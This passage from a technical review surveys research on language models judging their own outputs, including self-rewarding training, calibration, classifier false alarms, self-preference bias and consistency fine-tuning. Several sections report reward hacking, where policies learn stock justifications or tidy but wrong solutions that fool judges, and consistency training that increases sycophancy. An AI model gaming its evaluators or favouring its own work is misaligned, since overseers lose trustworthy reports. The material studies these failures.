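This *independence bound* is useful only if the judge can solve the task and a program can tell whether two answers match. It gives no protection for essays, which have no single answer to match. The judge in this experiment also had an unusual advantage, because it solved 93% of problems that the same model solved only 20% of the time when answering in the restricted format. In a loop where both roles work under the same conditions, the judge's committed answer is another answer from the policy, so rewarding a match resembles majority voting and has the same weakness.

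Zhou also used the judge's blind solutions as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

On programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each one, using its normal reasoning, and then selected a program it judged correct. The share of selected programs it accepted was 59 points higher than the share that passed hidden tests, compared with a gap of 20 points when it wrote only one program. When an 8-billion-parameter judge made the selection, committing to its own solution before judging reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points. The same step raised the gap from 59 to 64 points for the less capable 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

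Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in 12 rounds of eight, with the two best from each round serving as the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. The table counts the programs, out of 96 in each of two runs, that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests:

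| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the faulty programs merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch. The ordinary judge pointed to the line that caused this as a reason for a perfect score. In the second task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and in one run the programs ended up with exactly the same hidden-test score as that solution.

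Gozel recommends having the judge solve a few tasks beforehand and checking its solutions. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. At that rate, it might easily have committed to a wrong solution to the interval task too, so its two perfect runs may be partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts. When it judged that task without first committing to a solution, only 4 of the 96 programs both scored at least 0.8 and failed the hidden tests. The study covers just four small tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start.

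Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups in widely used evaluation software and found none that made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem, the same instruction that had failed in Zhou's test.

A second attempt can also repeat the first mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models answer questions about medical images and then answer again without seeing the original answer. This corrected only 13.9% of the errors on questions with two possible answers and 7.3% on open-ended questions.

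### When the effect is small, and when it is not

The inflation was much smaller when Zhou let the policy reason normally. Qwen3-4B then answered 84% of questions correctly on a variant of GSM8K, and the gap after training was about 9 points, although the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model was 89% accurate. Training Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts raised acceptance by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, but not in the other two.

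A small gap is to be expected from an accurate policy, because the gap can't exceed its error rate. It doesn't follow that reasoning protects a policy on problems it finds hard. In Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, small Qwen2.5 models wrote out their solutions to GSM8K problems, and GRPO trained them against frozen judges. The table shows results on new problems after 150 steps:

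| Policy | Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Training with the weakest judges nearly destroyed the smaller policy's ability. This also raised the ceiling on the gap, which Zhou had calculated from the policy's initial accuracy on the assumption that training would not lower it. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted wrong answers less often by the end. But even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of all wrong answers late in training. One of these answers described the pictures correctly but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead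 of 41.

Rewarding correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain in the smaller one. The use of the judge therefore explains the smaller policy's decline, but not its failure to improve.

Some mistakes that a judge rewards don't spread to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 points on the training questions but only 3 points on new ones. The students had mostly memorised a wrong answer to each training question, and those answers didn't apply to new questions.

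When a judge wrongly rejected answers across a whole category, the effect did spread to other questions in that category. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to training questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about other former capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked that reply, the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges tended to reject the same kind of correct answer. A preference for long answers also spread to new questions.

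The behaviors that carry over to new questions are therefore those a policy can apply without knowing the answer, such as writing in a certain style or following a rule about a type of question. This may be why Zhou's policy could fool judges on problems it hadn't trained on, since a policy can write a tidy solution that contains a mistake for any arithmetic problem.

### How much ground truth prevents a collapse

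A few known answers can be enough to discourage such general tricks. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with the reward

r(x, y) = log P("Yes")

for the question "Is the answer correct?". The judge was the model itself, updated throughout training. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with known answers as the reward. The comparison did not include random rewards, so some of the early gain may have come from learning the required format or from other habits of Qwen models.

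When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun repeating its final answer and writing empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the rewards from four different judges smoothed the curve but did not prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the correct answer for some of the training prompts. Accuracy remained stable with 10% of prompts and declined only slightly with 1%. They suggest that the known answers anchor the model's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also have helped. Raising the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1 to the reward, but if a judge shown the correct answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9, which can outweigh such gains on dozens of unlabelled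 prompts.

The 1% figure doesn't apply to all self-given rewards. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that reward hacking occasionally persisted on unlabelled data even when the labelled data gave reasonable rewards. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used known answers for a random 20% of competition-style mathematics problems and majority votes for the rest, and training still collapsed. Any labelled prompt can penalise a stock phrase, but a wrong majority answer is specific to its question, so a label on one problem does little to correct the vote on another. The problems were also much harder than those in GSM8K, so more of the votes were wrong.

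Choosing which problems to label worked better. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict where the majority was wrong and where a correction would change the rewards most. They labelled those problems, kept the votes that looked reliable and discarded the rest. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
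| Majority votes only | 36.5% |
| Votes, with 20% of problems labelled at random | 35.5% |
| Selected votes, with 20% of problems labelled by choice | 43.6% |
| Known answers to all problems | 44.6% |

With random labelling, leaving out the unlabelled problems altogether gave better results than training on the model's votes for them.

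## The model as a classifier of its own outputs

A developer can avoid these training failures by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and using its verdicts only on finished outputs. The verdicts can help pick the best of several answers, withhold an answer that is probably wrong, or flag text that is false or harmful. A blind spot in the model's judgment then can't change the kinds of output it writes. But a single wrong flag can block a good reply, whereas a training reward only has to favour better answers on average over thousands of examples.

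### Choosing among several answers

In *rejection sampling*, the model writes an answer, judges it, and tries again until it accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals the judge's precision. Most of the gain comes in the first few attempts. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time on a question and accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 77% with up to three attempts and 80% with up to ten, assuming it keeps its last attempt when it has accepted none.

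Lu and colleagues tested this by having each of 12 models judge its own answers and those of the other 11, which gave 144 combinations. The difference between precision and accuracy predicted the actual gain from resampling, and a developer can estimate that difference from one round of judging. The prediction was closer with ten attempts than with three.

The judge's accuracy does not predict this gain well. In the same study, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, but they gained no more from checking their own work.

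Selection also favours answers that the judge overrates, even without training. Suppose 2% of a model's answers to a question contain a particular mistake and always get the judge's top score. The chance of at least one such answer is 28% among 16 answers and 87% among 100. This may partly explain why the gap between acceptance and actual success was so much wider when Zhou's small model chose from 16 programs than when it wrote only one.

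### When most flags are false alarms

A classifier that flags harmful text usually looks for something rare. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and that the model flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. Harmless outputs are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If 20% of the outputs were harmful, as might happen when many users try to misuse the model, 82% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

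This judge would look excellent as a reward because it accepts 95% of harmless outputs and only 10% of harmful ones, so J = 0.85. It is also a useful filter, since only 0.1% of the outputs that pass are harmful. But it classifies only 95% of all outputs correctly, while a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of the time. Reducing the share of harmless outputs it flags from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of flags that are correct to 65%. Catching every harmful output instead of 90% would raise that share to only 17%.

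Whether 15% is good enough depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful output and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if p·M > (1 − p)·B, which is the same as

p > B / (B + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongly blocked reply, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and the developer should block all 585 outputs. If the two are equally bad, as they might be for minor errors of style, the threshold is 50% and the developer should block none. To apply the rule to individual outputs, the developer needs an accurate probability for each one.

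### Calibration and P(True)

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the model is right. For example, 80% of the answers it considers 80% likely to be correct should be correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, and offered two replies, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

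When judging answers taken from existing multiple-choice tests, half of them right, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated, but the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less. Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it classifies as valid and invalid.

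Showing the model several of its other answers before it judged one also improved its judgments on questions with short answers, but helped less with programs and mathematical solutions. One prompt about the third president of the United States listed James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, then asked the model to judge the answer "James Monroe".

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that judging improves faster than answering. Lu and colleagues' results for reasoning models don't support this as a general trend, and Zhou's lenient judge shows that even a recent model can say yes far too often when asked for a yes-or-no verdict.

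Training a model as an assistant can also distort its probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but dividing the logarithms of their probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling largely corrected this. The adjustment makes the model less confident without changing which option is most probable. With two options, for example, a probability of 99% becomes 86%.

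No adjustment of this kind makes a score valid for every base rate. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. Harmful texts in that set get a score of 90% nine times as often as harmless ones. If a developer uses the classifier where only 1 text in 100 is harmful, the odds that a text with this score is harmful are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

Good calibration on factual questions may not extend to less clear-cut judgments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". When the model helped experts with research, it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

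### Declining to answer

P(True) requires an answer to judge. To let the model decide whether to attempt a question, Kadavath and colleagues trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They had the model answer each training question 30 times and trained an extra output to predict the fraction of correct answers. This training relies on known answers, so P(IK) isn't purely the model's own judgment.

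The table shows how the largest model did after training on trivia alone and after training on all four tasks. "Ranking" is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher score than one it usually can't, so random scores would give 0.5. "Error" is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

| Test questions | Ranking, trivia only | Ranking, all four | Error, trivia only | Error, all four |
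|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |

After training on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were not much better than always predicting 50%. On stories, it gave nearly everything a low score and did worse than always predicting 50%. A threshold for declining to answer that works on one kind of question can therefore fail on another, even if the model still ranks the questions well.

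The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of factual knowledge that gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Under this rule, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. The extra right and wrong answers must have roughly cancelled out, so Mythos 5 would be the better choice only for users whom a wrong answer harms more than a right answer helps.

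### Whether models favour their own text

A model may also judge text more leniently because it wrote the text itself. This matters when the model compares its answers with other models' answers or decides whether to flag its own text. It matters less when the model chooses among its own answers, since leniency that applies equally to all of them doesn't change their ranking.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that leading models of the time preferred their own text. The better a model could tell its own text from that of others, the stronger its preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed a simpler cause. Judges may favour any text they find predictable, which usually includes their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing texts that were about equally predictable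 to the judge. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the most predictable quarter of outputs still scored 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. Predictability could therefore account for most of the preference on health questions, but not on programming tasks.

Some self-preference is justified, because a better model should prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

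Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the distinction as a formula. Let A be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let L be the average probability that it chooses its own answer in those cases, and let I be that probability when its own answer is worse. Then

bias = (1 − A)·I − A·(1 − L)

The first term is the share of cases in which the judge chooses its own answer when it shouldn't, and the second is the share in which it rejects its own answer when it should choose it. If A = 0.7, L = 0.9 and I = 0.5, the judge chooses its own answer 78% of the time, but its bias is only 8 points, which is the first term (15 points) minus the second (7 points).

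Even unearned credit doesn't prove favouritism, since a judge that can't solve a question may simply be guessing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and checked whether the judge chose it as often. The table gives four of their results, as the average probability that the judge chose the inferior answer over a better one:

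| Judge | Task | Its own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics | 41% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | 67% |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, and the rest was ordinary judging error. Results varied widely, however, and some of the larger Qwen and Llama models clearly favoured themselves on general knowledge. Written reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others, although *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had found that long reasoning reduced it.

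The error rate matters more than the cause of the errors to someone who relies on the model's verdicts. When Qwen2.5-72B had answered a general-knowledge question incorrectly, it preferred its own answer to a correct one 62% of the time. Without favouritism towards its own answers, it would still choose the wrong one about 43% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) keeps the answer the same and changes the judge. Each model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than a panel of other models did. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. This design can't distinguish favouritism from the effect of using the same knowledge to answer and to judge, because a model that has learned the wrong treatment will both recommend it and rank the recommendation highly.

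To test whether Claude is lenient towards its own outputs, Anthropic has it grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user, and tells it that either Claude or another company's model produced them. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts 0.1 points higher out of 10 when told they were Claude's, and was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports a bias of under 0.2 points for that model and a measurable bias in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

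These effects are small, but the test detects only the influence of the label. If Claude is lenient toward a transcript because it finds the reasoning natural, it will be equally lenient under both labels. To find that kind of leniency, a developer has to compare Claude's grades with those of people or unrelated models.

### Disagreement as a warning

Even an imperfect validator can show which answers need checking. If the model from the rejection sampling example produces 1,000 answers, the validator accepts 600, of which 120 are wrong, and rejects 400, of which 280 are wrong. Rejected answers are therefore wrong 70% of the time, compared with 20% for accepted ones. If the model withholds the rejected answers, it answers 60% of the questions with 80% accuracy. If a person checks and corrects them instead, overall accuracy rises to 88%.

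Flags can be worth acting on even if most are wrong, as long as a second check takes few resources. In the example with harmful outputs, suppose a second classifier with the same error rates examines only the 585 flagged outputs, and its errors are independent of the first one's. It confirms 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the confirmed flags are right. However, the two classifiers together miss 19 harmful outputs, while the first alone misses 10. If the second classifier is the same model and repeats its verdicts, the share of correct flags stays at 15%.

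Disagreement between the generator and the validator can't reveal a mistake that both make. In the first example, no one would check the 120 wrong answers that the validator accepted. A model with high confidence in a false claim will generate it and then judge it correct. The same happens with an outdated fact that the validator still accepts. Having the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the generator's can expose some of these errors, but only if the two answers differ.

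A different model can help if it makes different mistakes. If two validators each accept 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both would accept only 9% of wrong answers, or 36 of the 400 in the example. If they accept exactly the same wrong answers, both would accept all 120. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash fall between these two cases, since they accepted the same wrong share prices far more often than independence would predict.

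Lu and colleagues measured how much a judge's similarity to the solver weakens its checking. They converted each model's solutions into vectors that represent their meaning and compared them for 132 pairs of different models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the judge accepted. For pairs from different families, the gain from checking also fell significantly as similarity rose. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend a judge whose solutions differ from the solver's. Their results may understate the benefit of an unrelated judge, because the DeepSeek models they counted as a separate family were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further.

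## Training generation and validation to agree

A model's judgments can help detect its wrong answers only if the two sometimes disagree. Several groups have instead tried to remove this disagreement through training, hoping that a more consistent model will also be right more often.

### Consistency fine-tuning

Li and colleagues proposed a method called *consistency fine-tuning*, which needs no correct answers:

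1. The model replies to a set of generator queries.
2. The same model judges its replies in validator queries.
3. The researchers discard every pair in which the reply and the verdict are inconsistent.
4. They fine-tune the model on both halves of the remaining pairs.

The last step maximises

E[ log p(y_G | x_G) + log p(y_V | x_V) ]

where x_G and x_V are the generator and validator queries, and y_G and y_V are the model's replies to them. The fine-tuned model then produces the data for the next round, but training starts again from the original model each time. Where a generator query asks for a wrong answer, the pair survives only if the validator rejects that answer, so always replying "True" doesn't help.

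Three rounds of training raised the average consistency of Alpaca-30B from 65.1% to 85.9%, 93.0% and then 94.1%. The starting score was higher than the 59.9% in the original measurements mainly because the model now reasoned in writing on the two arithmetic tasks. Fine-tuning on all the pairs, without the filter, left consistency at 63.4%. The table shows each score, in per cent, before training, after one round and after three. The averages for the validator and generator are calculated from the task scores.

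| Task | Consistency | Validator accuracy | Generator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9 → 82.6 → 96.5 | 74.3 → 86.9 → 82.9 | 66.8 → 71.5 → 72.7 |
| Plan arithmetic | 71.2 → 82.4 → 97.0 | 97.0 → 96.5 → 96.3 | 44.1 → 63.1 → 47.5 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 49.0 → 87.0 → 98.0 | 81.7 → 91.6 → 99.6 | 41.8 → 77.7 → 83.7 |
| Question answering | 79.9 → 92.8 → 96.4 | 65.4 → 69.1 → 69.6 | 66.3 → 67.1 → 67.5 |
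| Style transfer | 75.9 → 90.6 → 93.9 | 75.4 → 82.7 → 85.3 | 89.2 → 92.2 → 88.4 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 → 79.7 → 82.8 | 85.7 → 96.2 → 96.7 | 75.4 → 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Average | 65.1 → 85.9 → 94.1 | 79.9 → 87.2 → 88.4 | 63.9 → 76.4 → 73.9 |

The generator and validator both improved on average, mostly in the first round. The largest gain was in prompt prioritisation. GPT-4 graded the generator's replies for that task, style transfer and harmful questions. Between the first and third rounds, consistency rose by another 8 points while the generator's average score fell by 2.5.

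Most of that fall came from plan arithmetic, where the generator ended at 47.5% although consistency reached 97%. A validator that is right 96% of the time should reject most of the generator's wrong answers, which would put consistency near 72%. The gap may arise because the task allows the model to change only one number in an equation, but the validator checks only whether the new equation is true. If the model changes two numbers, it can write a true equation that breaks the rule, and the filter will keep it. Or the researchers may have measured the validator's accuracy on other answers.

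On trivia, the model became 96.4% consistent but gave the right answer only 67.5% of the time. So it gave a wrong answer and then endorsed it on at least 29% of the questions, unless the scoring counted some right answers as wrong because of their wording. Li and colleagues warn that a model can be "consistent even when both the generator and the validator make mistakes". The trivia results suggest that their method doesn't always avoid this, though they believe it does.

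The gains in consistency carried over to material that was not in the training data. For example, consistency on new writing styles rose from 65.9% to 87.1%. These tests measured only consistency, so they don't show whether accuracy carried over too.

The method was less reliable with the smaller Alpaca-7B, which Li and colleagues tested on two tasks. On style transfer, consistency rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, but the generator's score fell from 61.2% to 59.8%. On harmful questions, the validator scored 85.1%, lower than the 89.9% it reached after training on the unfiltered pairs. Li and colleagues suspect that the smaller model was too inaccurate at the start for its consistent pairs to be good training data.

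### Why agreement can point to the truth

Li and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy to filtering, since an answer that both roles support is more likely to be correct. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. When they agree, they are right 49/58 of the time, or about 84%.

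If their errors are not independent, let w be the share of questions on which both are wrong. Since each is wrong 30% of the time, they disagree on 2 · (0.3 − w) of the questions, and both are right on the remaining 0.4 + w. Therefore

accuracy when they agree = (0.4 + w) / (0.4 + 2w)

With w = 0.09 this gives the 84% above, and with w = 0.2 it gives 75%. If the judges make exactly the same mistakes, w is 0.3 and the accuracy is 70%, the same as for either judge alone. Accuracy can also be lower when judges agree. Two independent judges who are each right 40% of the time are right on only 31% of the questions they agree on.

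Li and colleagues compare their method to *co-training*, an older technique for learning from unlabelled data. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) used it to classify university web pages. One classifier uses the words on a page, and the other uses the words in links to it. If a link contains the phrase "my advisor", the page it points to is probably a faculty member's home page, so the link classifier can label that page as a training example for the page classifier. The page classifier can also label examples for the link classifier.

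Blum and Mitchell proved that this can turn a predictor only slightly better than chance into one of any desired accuracy. The proof assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent once the page's true class is known, and that the classes can be learned from examples with random labelling errors.

They also noted that, under this independence assumption, agreement alone doesn't identify the true labels. Two classifiers would also agree perfectly if they labelled every page positive, labelled every page negative, or reversed every true label. For training to find the right solution, the initial predictor's labels have to correlate positively with the true ones. Li and colleagues' random requests rule out a validator that always gives the same verdict, but they don't rule out reversal. A model would be 100% consistent if it gave wrong answers when asked for right ones, gave right answers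 when asked for wrong ones, and called every wrong answer "True" and every right one "False".

### How independent two prompts can be

Blum and Mitchell thought independence somewhat plausible for web pages because different people write a page and the links to it, but their theorem made them doubt it. They point out that unlabelled data may provide no useful information when the two views of each example are identical. A generator and a validator are probably closer to that extreme than pages and links are, because the generator and validator share all their parameters and training data, and the validator sees the answer it is supposed to assess independently.

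Li and colleagues' trivia results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy improves if we keep only the answers on which the generator and validator agree. Before training, the generator was right on 66.3% of questions and the validator on 65.4%. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 55% of questions and been right on 79% of those. They actually agreed on 79.9%. Li and colleagues report that consistent answers scored 10% higher than inconsistent ones. If this means 10 percentage points and applies to the original model, about 68% of the consistent answers were right, only 2 points more than for all the generator's answers.

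Co-training doesn't require full independence between the two views of the data. In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang argue that earlier proofs relied on assumptions that real data are unlikely to satisfy. They propose a much weaker condition, roughly that there are always enough examples on which only one of the two classifiers is confident. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) finds that co-training can still help when neither view is enough to determine the right label, if the views provide diverse information. For a language model, this suggests that a validator should use a different method from the generator, such as multiplying two proposed factors or running a program. Rewording the question is less likely to provide new information.

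### Moving one role toward the other

Consistency fine-tuning changes both roles. If one is known to be more accurate, a developer can train the other to match it. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues tried both directions, but their main method moves the validator toward the generator. They take two question-answer pairs, w and l, where the generator gives a clearly higher probability to the answer in w. Training then minimises

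− log σ( β · [ log P("Yes" | w) − log P("Yes" | l) ] )

where P("Yes") is the probability that the validator accepts the answer and β sets how strongly training responds to the difference. The validator thus learns to rank answers in the same order as the generator. The reverse method, RankAlign-V2G, orders the pairs by the validator's probabilities and puts the generator's probabilities of the two answers into the same formula.

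The main method raised the correlation between the two roles' scores by an average of 0.318. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. The generator's score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first. Each cell lists the figures for the original model, the main method and the reverse method, in that order.

| Task | Correlation | Generator score |
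|---|---|---|
| Naming a category | 0.76, 0.94, 0.87 | 0.19, 0.22, 0.43 |
| Replacing a word in context | 0.58, 0.77, 0.47 | 0.18, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Predicting the next word | 0.06, 0.60, 0.11 | 0.79, 0.53, 0.69 |
| Trivia | 0.19, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.53, 0.10, 0.17 |

On trivia, the main method nearly tripled the correlation but made both the generator and the validator worse. The generator's score fell from 0.53 to 0.10, and the share of right answers that the validator accepted fell from 64% to 40%. In the two Llama models tested, the generator's score fell much less on trivia and next-word prediction. The formula has no term to protect the generator's accuracy when the parameters it shares with the validator change.

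The reverse method improved the correlation less, but it more than doubled the generator's score for naming categories. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the validator's probabilities may be less well calibrated than the generator's and therefore a worse guide.

A later method, FLORA, moves only the generator toward the validator and uses some correct labels. Rodriguez and colleagues designed it for tasks on which the validator is the more accurate of the two. For two answers to the same prompt, where the validator clearly prefers y⁺ to y⁻, it minimises

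− log σ( s(y⁺ | x) − s(y⁻ | x) )

where s is the generator's log-probability after either of the two corrections for how common an answer is. For labelled answers, further terms train the generator to write the correct ones and the validator to judge them all correctly. The method discards a labelled pair if the validator's preference conflicts with the labels, so known answers overrule the validator.

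The researchers tested FLORA on following precise instructions, writing Python programs and naming members of a category. Most of the candidate answers came from other models. The table shows the percentage chance that the generator's corrected score is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. "Labels only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled answers, and the FLORA column gives the better of the two corrections.

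| Task and model | Original | Labels only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 85.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Python, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| Python, Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Categories, Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

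FLORA beat training on labels alone by 4 to 11 points in five of the six cases, so agreement with the validator helped beyond what the labels provided. But much of the improvement on Python programs and categories came from the labels, and labels alone worked best for Qwen on programs. The comparison also favors FLORA because it uses the better of two corrections in each case. The other correction left Gemma-2-9B at 60.8% on instructions, far below the original model.

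FLORA also improved agreement between the generator and the validator. For Gemma-2-9B on instructions, it raised their correlation from 0.36 to 0.63, while an adapted version of consistency fine-tuning reduced it to 0.01. Validator accuracy rose on instructions and programs but fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points on categories, which is within the margin of error. FLORA makes the generator better at ranking a fixed set of candidates, but a user typically sees only one answer, and Rodriguez and colleagues haven't shown that FLORA improves the answer a model gives first.

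### When training stabilises bad behaviour

FLORA's combination of consistency with known answers follows a pattern that Pres and colleagues recommend. They write it in general form as maximising

L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

where L is an ordinary training objective, φ is the consistency score and λ sets its weight. With φ alone, a model might avoid contradictions by giving such cautious answers that they are of little use. Pres and colleagues also leave open when consistency makes a model harmfully rigid.

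Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what consistency training does to models that already misbehave. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of it. In one, a form of self-rewarding, the model learned to reproduce its own answers with its own scores attached. Others selected the answer with the highest average log-probability, or trained the model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue.

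Training usually reduced reward hacking and *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. The same training usually increased *sycophancy*, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem. Depending on the method, 12% to 42% of runs reduced it.

Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more or less common depending on whether higher-scoring answers are more or less likely to have it. But this effect can't explain most of their results. Fine-tuning on the models' own answers without selection produced much of the reduction in the less stable faults. Selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. The improvements are therefore weak evidence that agreement itself makes models behave better.

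### Agreement with an outside standard

A developer can also reward a model for judging its work as an outside verifier does. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. They collected 17,503 problems from contests and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then trained a verifier with the reward

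1 − | verifier's score − expert's score |

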